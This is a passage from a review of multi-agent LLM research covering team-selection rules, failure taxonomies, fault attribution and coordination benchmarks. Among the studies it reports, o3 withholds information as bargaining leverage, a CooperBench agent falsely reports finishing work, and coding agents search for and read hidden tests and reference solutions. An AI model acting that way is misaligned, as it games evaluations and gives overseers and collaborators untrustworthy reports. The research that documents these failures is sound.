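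Each score also comes from only 20 tasks, with a typical confidence interval of 20 points either side. Yang and Shi (2026) point out in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* that this uncertainty can make the rule look better than it is. Suppose a single agent and a team would both solve 45 per cent of a very long test. If the single agent happens to solve 7 of 20 tasks, it scores below the threshold and the team will probably look better. If it happens to solve 11, it scores above the threshold and the team will probably look worse. The rule seems right both times, although the systems are equally good. In Yang and Shi's simulation of a test this size, the rule correctly predicted whether the team would look better or worse 60 per cent of the time when ability had no effect on the gain.

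Small tests of coordination can mislead in other ways. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) retracted an 18-point gap between designs, found in a single run, after it failed to replicate. Developers applying the rule should therefore measure the single agent on more than 20 tasks. Even with 100 tasks, the margin of error is about 10 points.

The equation also picked the best of the five architectures in 87 per cent of held-out configurations, compared with 20 per cent for a random choice and 54 per cent for a choice based on model capability alone. These configurations came from the benchmarks used to fit the equation, so the journal abstract presents the equation as a tool for choosing within a domain and calls the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

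### What happened to the 17-fold error figure

The early preprint listed error amplification as one of its three main effects. It reported that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, while centralized teams amplified them only 4.4 times because an orchestrator checked the workers' output. In a January 2026 blog post, Kim and colleagues described the measure as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result.

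The revised preprint explains that the larger figures estimate extra work caused by coordination failures, based on the tokens in the agents' records. They can't be ratios of failure rates, because single agents failed 53.4 per cent of tasks on average, and even a team that failed every task would have only 1.9 times as many failures. Independent teams failed 63 per cent, or 1.18 times as many. The preprint also gives a separate task-level ratio of about 1.1 to 1.3.

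In the revised regression, error amplification has no significant overall effect on success (p = 0.658). The journal abstract omits the 17.2 figure and reports only that architectures with more amplification do relatively worse where the single agent is already strong. This narrower effect is significant after correcting for similar configurations (p = 0.030), but not after the separate correction for testing 19 coefficients at once. The checking that Kim and colleagues credit to the orchestrator may still be useful, but these results give little reason to expect it to cut mistakes to a quarter.

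### Stronger models and other tasks

Kim and colleagues tested three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, all with higher general capability scores than the models used to fit the equation:

| Model | Single agent | Best team | Architecture the equation chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% | Hybrid, which scored 39% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36% | 50% | Hybrid, which scored 44% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34% | 48% | Hybrid, which scored 40% |

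The model with the best single-agent score gained least, as the rule implies, but the equation predicted the wrong architecture every time. The results also provide little evidence about strong baselines, because no single agent scored above 45 per cent. They show that the threshold applies to a model's score on a particular task, so a more capable model can still gain from a team if the task is hard enough.

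Teams seem to help on some tasks even when a single agent scores well above the threshold. A co-author told VentureBeat that coordination remains valuable on tasks that split naturally into parts "regardless of model capability", which seems to conflict with a universal cut-off. In Kim and colleagues' own finance results, OpenAI's models averaged 46.5 per cent alone and 79 per cent in centralized teams, although another passage gives the single-agent figure as 39 per cent. Geng and Neubig's coding teams also outperformed a single Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent that already scored above 50 per cent.

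*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest exception. The researchers generated questions about investors who had bought and sold shares. A system had to find the relevant prices in long tables, calculate when each investor would reach a target profit, and identify who reached it first or last. GPT-5 scored 57.0 per cent when a vote among five attempts decided each answer. A team of agents designed by the researchers scored 96.5 per cent at a similar cost. One agent turned the question into a structured description, others extracted prices and did the calculations for each investor in parallel, and ordinary code compared the results.

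Here the stronger model gained most. The same design raised the score of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, from 26.1 to 36.1 per cent but did not help GPT-4o, which kept making errors in retrieval and arithmetic. Jwalapuram and colleagues infer that a model needs a minimum level of competence before a team can help. That may hold for this task but not in general, since GPT-5 nano rose from 5 to 35 per cent on SWE-bench Verified in Kim and colleagues' centralized team. Jwalapuram and colleagues also designed the task and the team to suit each other, and part of the gain may come from the code. A single agent that could write and run its own program might do as well.

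Yang and Shi tested the rule in customer service, which Kim and colleagues hadn't covered. They compared a single agent with a team made up of an orchestrator that talked to a simulated customer, an agent that operated the database and an adviser on company policy. The comparison used about 7,950 conversations about flights, shopping and telephone problems. The team could write up to four times as many tokens as a fairly long single-agent conversation, but it did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 pairs of model and domain that passed the technical checks, and about equally well in the other.

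In two of these pairs, the single agent scored clearly below 45 per cent, so the rule predicted a gain, but the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. Even without a token limit, the team at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times as many tokens. However, the orchestrator couldn't see the descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent made only about a quarter of the requested changes exactly as instructed. A repair raised that share to 72 per cent in a small trial, but Yang and Shi didn't rerun the experiment. Their results show that a low single-agent score doesn't guarantee a gain, but are weaker evidence of how a better-equipped team would have done.

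Splitting a programming task among agents can lower the scores of stronger and weaker models by similar amounts. In *The Specification Gap* (2026), separate agents worked on parts of the same code, which lowered scores by an average of 31.5 points for Claude Sonnet and 32.3 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The loss also changed little when vaguer specifications reduced the single agent's score from about 88 to 55 per cent. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when they work in pairs.

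A single agent's score also reflects more than its ability. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi notes that studies find high and low baselines on different benchmarks, so the nature of the task could explain what looks like an effect of ability. PlanCraft, for example, has a higher baseline than Finance Agent and also more sequential work. A strong agent has less room to gain because accuracy can't exceed 100 per cent, though this can't explain an outright loss. Two models with similar scores can also fail for different reasons and so gain very different amounts from a team, as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did in Sourati and colleagues' experiment.

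### From three agents to 512

Earlier research was more optimistic about adding agents. *More Agents Is All You Need* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reported that performance rises with the number of agents. Its agents answered separately and voted, so the result is mainly evidence that sampling more answers helps. *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Qian, Xie and colleagues, 2025), from the group behind ChatDev, studied agents that communicate. It described logistic growth, in which performance rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off as agents are added.

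Kim and colleagues found earlier limits when they varied team size from one to nine on two Gemini models. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while decentralized teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked with fewer. They also fitted a curve to the number of turns $T$ that a team of $n$ agents needs:

$$T = 2.72\,(n + 0.5)^{1.724}.$$

The curve predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. Kim and colleagues conclude that, under a fixed budget, teams of more than three or four agents leave each agent too little room to reason. The curve is a rough guide at best because it treats all structures alike, although teams of three averaged 11 turns without communication and 26 with debate. A limit of four agents is also hard to reconcile with the fact that one model did best with seven.

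Adding a stronger model to a team didn't reliably help either. On BrowseComp-Plus, centralized teams that mixed models scored on average 12.6 points below teams using only the stronger one. Teams that combined a strong and a weak model from the same company did better with the strong model as the worker than as the orchestrator. That held for all three companies, but the differences were only two to five points.

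Venkatesh and Cui (2026), in *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, went much further, with groups of 8 to 512 agents. They recorded over 1.5 million interactions and traced each claim an agent made to the later claims that built on it. An agent could delegate part of a problem, revise a claim, contradict it or merge several claims into one. Most claims led to little further work, but a few led to very long chains of claims. Claims that drew early attention tended to attract more, so a small number of agents did a large share of the work.

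As groups grew, delegation and contradiction increased faster than merging. Venkatesh and Cui call this an integration bottleneck, meaning that the group produces more partial results and disagreements than it resolves. To test this explanation, they added a mechanism that prompts agents to merge claims when the imbalance passes a set level. Success rates rose, with the largest gains where the imbalance had been worst. This supports their explanation better than the correlation alone. But they gave larger groups more work, so the study doesn't show whether 512 agents would do the same job better than eight agents or one.

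### Letting a program search for the structure

If no structure suits every task, a program could look for a suitable one. AFlow, a method from 2025, represents each workflow as Python code with a set of prompts and improves it by tree search:

1. Select a promising workflow from those tried so far.
2. Have a language model change its code or prompts.
3. Run the new version on a set of validation problems.
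4. Record the score, which influences the next selection.

AFlow optimises the score on the validation problems and produces one workflow for the whole task. *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) ran a modified version for 20 rounds, testing each candidate on 20 problems, so the choice between two designs could rest on very little data. A search that keeps the highest of many noisy scores may keep a workflow that scored well by chance.

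MaAS, also from 2025, chooses a structure for each question. A controller picks operations one at a time, such as a plain model call, a vote or a round of self-criticism, and stops when it reaches a threshold. Training weighs accuracy against cost, so easy questions should get shorter workflows than hard ones.

Later papers that used these methods as baselines report modest gains. In *EvoMAS* (2026), AFlow scored 1.3 to 3.0 points above a single agent on a set of hard reasoning problems, even though it combined three answers. The averages in *FlowMAS* (2026) imply that existing search methods beat hand-designed teams by about two points.

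Jwalapuram and colleagues compared six automatic methods, including AFlow and MaAS, with a vote among five answers from one model. Their tests covered science questions, advanced maths, software repair and web research. Voting usually did as well or better, often at less than a tenth of the cost. The clearest exception was advanced maths with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The costs include the search for a workflow, which a developer pays for only once, so the gap would narrow if the workflow handled many questions.

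The workflows help explain the results. Of the 14 that AFlow produced, seven ran the same prompt three times and combined the answers, which is in effect voting with fewer samples. Four of those seven scored below the five-answer vote. With GPT-5, MaAS made mostly plain model calls on web research, averaging 1.4 per question. On science questions, it spread its choices almost evenly over the available operations and did no better than voting. Jwalapuram and colleagues argue that a strong model gets similar results from every operation, so the controller has little to learn from except cost.

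The automatic methods did little better on the investor questions, even though those questions suit a team unusually well. Only three combinations of method and model beat voting by a statistically significant margin. They scored 4.3 to 6.6 points higher than voting and cost 1.9 to 5 times as much. The hand-designed team gained 39.5 points with GPT-5, so the automatic methods missed a much better structure.

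## How multi-agent runs fail

A score can show that a team did worse than a single agent but not why, so researchers read the traces of individual runs. Many classify the failures they find using MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025).

### Fourteen kinds of failure

Cemri and colleagues began with 150 traces. Human experts noted whatever went wrong in each, without a fixed list, and grouped similar faults. Annotators then labelled the same traces independently and revised the definitions where they disagreed. Their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

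$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ the share expected by chance. If chance alone would produce 50 per cent agreement, a kappa of 0.88 means that the annotators agreed 94 per cent of the time. This shows that people who helped to refine the definitions can apply them consistently, though outsiders might agree less.

The full dataset has more than 1,600 traces from seven systems, including ChatDev, MetaGPT, AG2 and Magentic-One. A language model labelled most of them, and its agreement with the human labels was lower (a kappa of 0.77).

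| Group | Share of failures | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating a step (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), disobeying a role (1.5%) |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 32.3% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) |
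| Task verification | 23.5% | Checking wrongly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

In the first group, for example, a user asked ChatDev for a chess game that accepts standard notation such as "Qd4", but ChatDev wrote one that accepts pairs of coordinates. In the second, a supervisor agent repeatedly failed to log in to an account. A phone agent had the required username format but didn't share it, and the supervisor didn't request it. In the third, ChatDev's reviewers passed a chess program because the code compiled, without checking it against the rules of chess.

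The researchers tried two repairs on ChatDev and tested them on 32 programming tasks. Clearer role instructions raised the number of successes from 8 (25.0 per cent) to 11 (34.4 per cent). A new structure, which let the team return to earlier phases until a senior agent confirmed that it had dealt with every review, raised it to 13 (40.6 per cent). With so few tasks, the gains are uncertain, and ChatDev still failed most of the tasks. On HumanEval, where ChatDev already solved 89.6 per cent of the problems, the better repair added 1.9 points. In AG2, clearer prompts raised GPT-4's score on maths problems by five points, but a new structure added less than one.

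### Faults that one agent could make alone

MAST's categories don't separate coordination failures from other failures. The four most common modes, which make up 53 per cent of failures, are repeating a step, acting against one's own reasoning, not recognising when to stop, and disobeying the task instructions. An agent working alone can make all four mistakes. Only two modes, withholding information and ignoring another agent's input, require a second agent by definition, and they account for less than 3 per cent of failures. That figure probably understates coordination failures, because withheld information is hard to spot in a trace and an agent may drift off the task because of a bad message from another agent.

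Later studies have had trouble with the same boundary. *LumiMAS* (2025), a monitoring system, links hallucination (when a model makes up false information) to three failure modes in the inter-agent group, although a model working alone can also hallucinate. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that act for different people and keep private information. It argues that step repetition, lost history and conversation resets presuppose a shared process, so they don't arise when each agent holds its own context.

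The labels can still help developers see which failures a structure is prone to. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov compared three failures from their prediction-market experiment with the failure modes in MAST. When agents criticised one another, those with a correct minority view gave it up, which is a communication failure and an instance of conformity. In a pipeline, later stages committed to a confident forecast without checking that the earlier evidence had any substance, which is a verification failure. In the third case, agents seeking consensus settled on a midpoint, and no MAST mode fitted well. These are single cases, so they don't show how common such failures are.

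The failure counts in MAST, a taxonomy of multi-agent failures, come only from multi-agent runs. Giving a single agent the same tasks and comparing its failures with the team's would better isolate the failures caused by coordination.

### Finding the step that went wrong

Failure attribution means identifying the agent and the step responsible for a failed run. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, look for the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark of 220 annotated traces, instead looks for the point of no return. If $\mathcal{C}(\mathcal{T}_{\le t})$ is the set of feasible ways to continue a run after step $t$, and $\Omega$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the responsible step is

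$$t^* = \min\{t : \Omega(\mathcal{T}_{\le t} \oplus \mathcal{T}') = 0 \text{ for all } \mathcal{T}' \in \mathcal{C}(\mathcal{T}_{\le t})\}.$$

Different agents can be at fault under the two definitions. Suppose the newspaper's finder leaves out the footnote about the counting method, and the sceptic could open the source but approves the figure anyway. Correcting the finder's step would have saved the run, so the finder is at fault under the first definition. Failure became inevitable only when the sceptic approved the figure, so the sceptic is at fault under the second. The second definition is hard to apply strictly, since nobody can try every way the run could continue and a model might recover by luck.

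Zhang and colleagues collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems and had people mark the agent and step responsible for each failure. They then tested three automatic methods: giving a model the whole log at once, showing it one step at a time, and repeatedly asking it which half of the log contains the error. The highest accuracy was 53.5 per cent for identifying the agent and 14.2 per cent for identifying the step. Some methods did worse than random guessing, and reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 didn't solve the problem. Those models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

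Failed runs are hard to diagnose, partly because they often finish without any error message. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, found this pattern. Several models also gave different causes for the same failures when they were shown only the final response and the correct answer. Diagnosis is a problem for every structure, but especially for long group chats and event-driven systems, where the first error may occur many messages before the visible one.

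### Planting the fault

*OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) plants errors at known points to measure how they spread and whether a system recovers. The researchers simulated a team with live calls to a single Claude agent, which worked through a chain of arithmetic steps, and they wrote the faults into its prompts. They also presented the same calculation as a loan application passing through four roles, such as risk analyst and compliance officer.

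| Planted fault | Recovered, arithmetic | Recovered, loan application |
|---|---|---|
| A tool fails | 100% | 70% |
| An instruction is ambiguous | 30% | 40% |
| The context contains a wrong value | 0% | 0% |
| Two agents' outputs conflict | 0% | 0% |
| An agent acts too early | 0% | 0% |

When a tool failed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually did the calculation by hand. It had no such warning when a number was wrong but plausible. Retrying didn't help with the last three faults because the error was still in the prompt, and the retries delayed detection.

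The researchers then planted one error near the start of chains of three to seven stages. Excluding tool failures, the error corrupted an average of 0.9 later stages in the shortest chain and 4.7 in the longest. This growth was largely built into the experiment, because each stage needed the previous stage's value. The experiment illustrates how pipelines spread errors but doesn't measure how far errors spread in real ones.

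In a generous test, the researchers gave the model a trusted copy of the earlier value and let it correct the chain. It recovered from 67 per cent of silent faults, compared with 8 per cent without the copy. A checker in a deployed pipeline therefore needs an independent source, such as the original documents.

Chen and colleagues also tested misrouting, a risk for any system with a router or an orchestrator. Four routers had to choose how to handle 26 tasks, for example by using a tool or splitting the task up. A router that followed surface labels was right on all 16 tasks with accurate labels and on none of the ten with missing or misleading ones. Claude got all 26 right. A simple program that compared the words of each description with standard examples also got the ten difficult tasks right, so reading the descriptions was enough to fix the failure, even without a language model. The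 researchers wrote those ten tasks to defeat the label-based router, so its score on them can't be used to estimate how often such routers fail in practice.

### Pairs of coding agents

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study, compared pairs of agents with a single agent doing the same work. Its 652 tasks come from 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages. Each task has two compatible features that usually require changes to the same code. In a pair, each agent sees only its own feature and works in its own copy of the program, but the two can message each other at any time. The software then merges their changes, using a small model to resolve trivial conflicts such as formatting differences, and runs the tests for both features.

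Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on about 25 per cent of the tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent that implemented both features. Each agent could take up to 100 actions, so the pairs apparently did worse despite a larger combined allowance. In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 46.5 with three and 30.0 with four. If each extra agent brought another feature, some decline was inevitable, because every feature has to work. But if the features succeeded or failed independently, the two-agent result would imply about 57 per cent with three agents and 47 with four, so the added agents probably lowered the success rate further.

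The agents used up to a fifth of their steps for messaging, which reduced merge conflicts but made no significant difference to success. Khatua and colleagues explain this by distinguishing agreement on where to edit from agreement on what to build. In one run, the agents agreed exactly which lines each would change but never discussed the parameter values their code had to share, so the program failed even though the changes merged cleanly.

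The researchers read 50 failed runs to find the causes:

- In 42 per cent, an agent held a wrong belief about its partner's work. One agent heard exactly where its partner would insert some code, then carried on as if that code wouldn't exist.
- In 32 per cent, an agent broke a commitment. One promised to add a check at lines 100–104 and later reported that it was done, but the merged program didn't contain it.
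- In 26 per cent, communication broke down. One agent asked which approach its partner preferred and received no answer.

Even a clear warning from one agent to another can fail. In an exchange that Stanford HAI reproduces, one agent told its partner that adding a certain header and data type would cause a conflict. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including both, and did so.

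When an agent sent a plan in its first message, 29.4 per cent of runs had merge conflicts, compared with 51.5 per cent of other runs. Runs without conflicts also had more references to specific lines and files. These are correlations, and easier tasks may also be easier to plan, although the association with early plans held at most levels of difficulty. Changing the prompts helped only marginally. The researchers suggest that agents paste the exact interface they have agreed on, so that their partners can check it, and that developers train agents to coordinate, but they didn't test either remedy.

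The results apply most directly to peer agents that write code at the same time in separate workspaces. Most human programmers would inspect or test the combined program before the final merge, but neither agent could. Geng and Neubig's agent teams merged and tested their changes during the run, and they beat a single agent. Repeated integration is therefore the best-supported fix, although the tasks differed.

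### Half a map each

Agents can fail to cooperate even on a much simpler task. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) had 32 models solve mazes on a six-by-six grid. In the paired version, each agent received a map with about half the squares hidden, and the two maps together showed the whole maze. The agents had to agree on every move. They could converse in any format, and a third model extracted the agreed route from the transcript.

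Each model also tried to solve the maps alone, first with the full map and then with both half-maps. Half the models were nearly perfect with the full map, and about a third did significantly worse with two half-maps. Almost all did worse again when they had to work with a copy of themselves. Small models distilled from larger ones (trained to imitate them) often lost the most. The comparison with two half-maps rules out the simplest explanation, that the model can't combine the information. But part of the remaining gap may come from negotiating each move over as many as 50 turns, which a single agent doesn't have to do.

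In one failed run, an agent gave positions as row then column while its partner used column then row. The start and goal were at (1,1) and (5,5), which are the same in either order, so neither agent noticed the difference at first. OpenAI's o3 tended to avoid such problems by defining its coordinates in the first message and asking for the squares it couldn't see.

The choice of first speaker matters because early messages set the conventions. On a scale where 1 means reaching the goal, o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini together scored 0.77 when o3 started and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. Davidson and colleagues then had o3 write only the opening message before a weaker model took over. This greatly improved the results of both weaker models they tried, even though o3 had seen only half the map and couldn't just tell them the route. Bringing o3 in later worked less well, and after four messages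 between weak models it struggled to recover.

This remedy suits group chats and handoffs in which agents hold different information and have no set format. A developer who controls all the agents could also specify the coordinate system in the agents' prompts. That would cost less than using a stronger model, but it works only if the developer foresees the misunderstanding.

### Unable or unwilling to share

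An agent may fail to pass on information because it doesn't know how to or because it chooses not to. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) separated these explanations in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, using a game for ten copies of one model. Each agent held some of 100 pieces of information and needed four particular pieces to complete a task. A public directory showed who held what. Agents could request and send information without penalty, kept their own copies of what they sent, and were told to maximise the group's revenue. A simple program that requested, shared and submitted everything promptly completed about 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

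The researchers then automated one side of the exchange. If software makes all the requests, a poor score suggests that the agents don't send what others need. If software answers all the requests, a poor score suggests that the agents don't ask for what they need or don't submit finished tasks. The first three columns of figures show performance as a percentage of the simple program's, and the last two show the relative change in completed tasks after two repairs.

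| Model | No automation | Requests automated | Replies automated | Explicit rules | Bonus for sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 | +2% | +1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 | +6% | −5% |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 | +25% | +20% |
| GPT-5 mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 | +99% | +75% |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 | +83% | +191% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 | +64% | +20% |

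The evidence for withholding is strongest for o3. It did well when software answered requests, and 39 per cent of its private notes mentioned withholding or leverage. One read, "Q50 (value 100) will be a great bargaining chip." Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote no such notes. A bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece shared nearly tripled o3's output.

The evidence for unwillingness is weaker for o3-mini. Without automation, it answered 95 per cent of requests and reached half the maximum score. When software made the requests, its score fell to 17 per cent. Unwillingness alone can't explain that drop, because o3-mini had answered nearly every request before. The automatic requests may have overwhelmed the agents or changed how they understood the game. The fixes don't cleanly separate the two kinds of failure either. GPT-5 mini appeared to withhold information, yet it improved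 more with explicit rules about when to ask, send and submit than with the bonus.

The failure matters most in structures where peers must request information from one another. An orchestrator that collects every worker's full report depends less on voluntary sharing, though it can become a bottleneck. Explicit rules are the easier fix to try first, because they helped all eight models in the study. Hiding other agents' revenue and progress was riskier, because it lowered Claude Sonnet 4's output by 15 per cent. Yadav and colleagues conclude that capability doesn't predict cooperation, but eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

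### Measuring coordination among coding agents

In August 2026, Destefanis and Aste published measurements of 1,902 programming runs by teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents. They recorded each run as a network that changes over time, in which agents and files are the nodes and every message, file read and file write is a link. The network can show coordination that isn't visible in the finished code.

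The number of direct messages at first grew almost with the square of the team's size, then levelled off in the largest teams as agents began to broadcast. Much of the growth came from a round of introductions early in the run. When eight agents shared a specification in four parts, the four agents with nothing to contribute sent 62 per cent of the messages, because they had to ask the others for everything. The obvious fix is to start no more agents than there are parts.

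Requiring agents to communicate through shared files cut output tokens by about 42 per cent for teams of eight on this task, because one agent can write a file once and many others can read it. The same rule added work on a task with a chain of steps, where agents already coordinated mostly through files.

Naming one agent as coordinator in its prompt didn't lead the other agents to route their messages through it, and didn't reliably raise the success rate. This coordinator had only a title, so the result isn't evidence against orchestrators in general. Discussion also failed to settle a rounding rule that fell between two agents' parts of the invoice calculation.

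The researchers also found that agents looked for the hidden tests and the reference solution, although no prompt mentioned them. In the main runs agents could access both, and some read them, so those success rates may be too high. The researchers then sealed the environment and replaced the tests with marked placeholder files. Agents still searched in about four fifths of 244 further runs but found nothing useful, and the results for coordinators and shared files still held.
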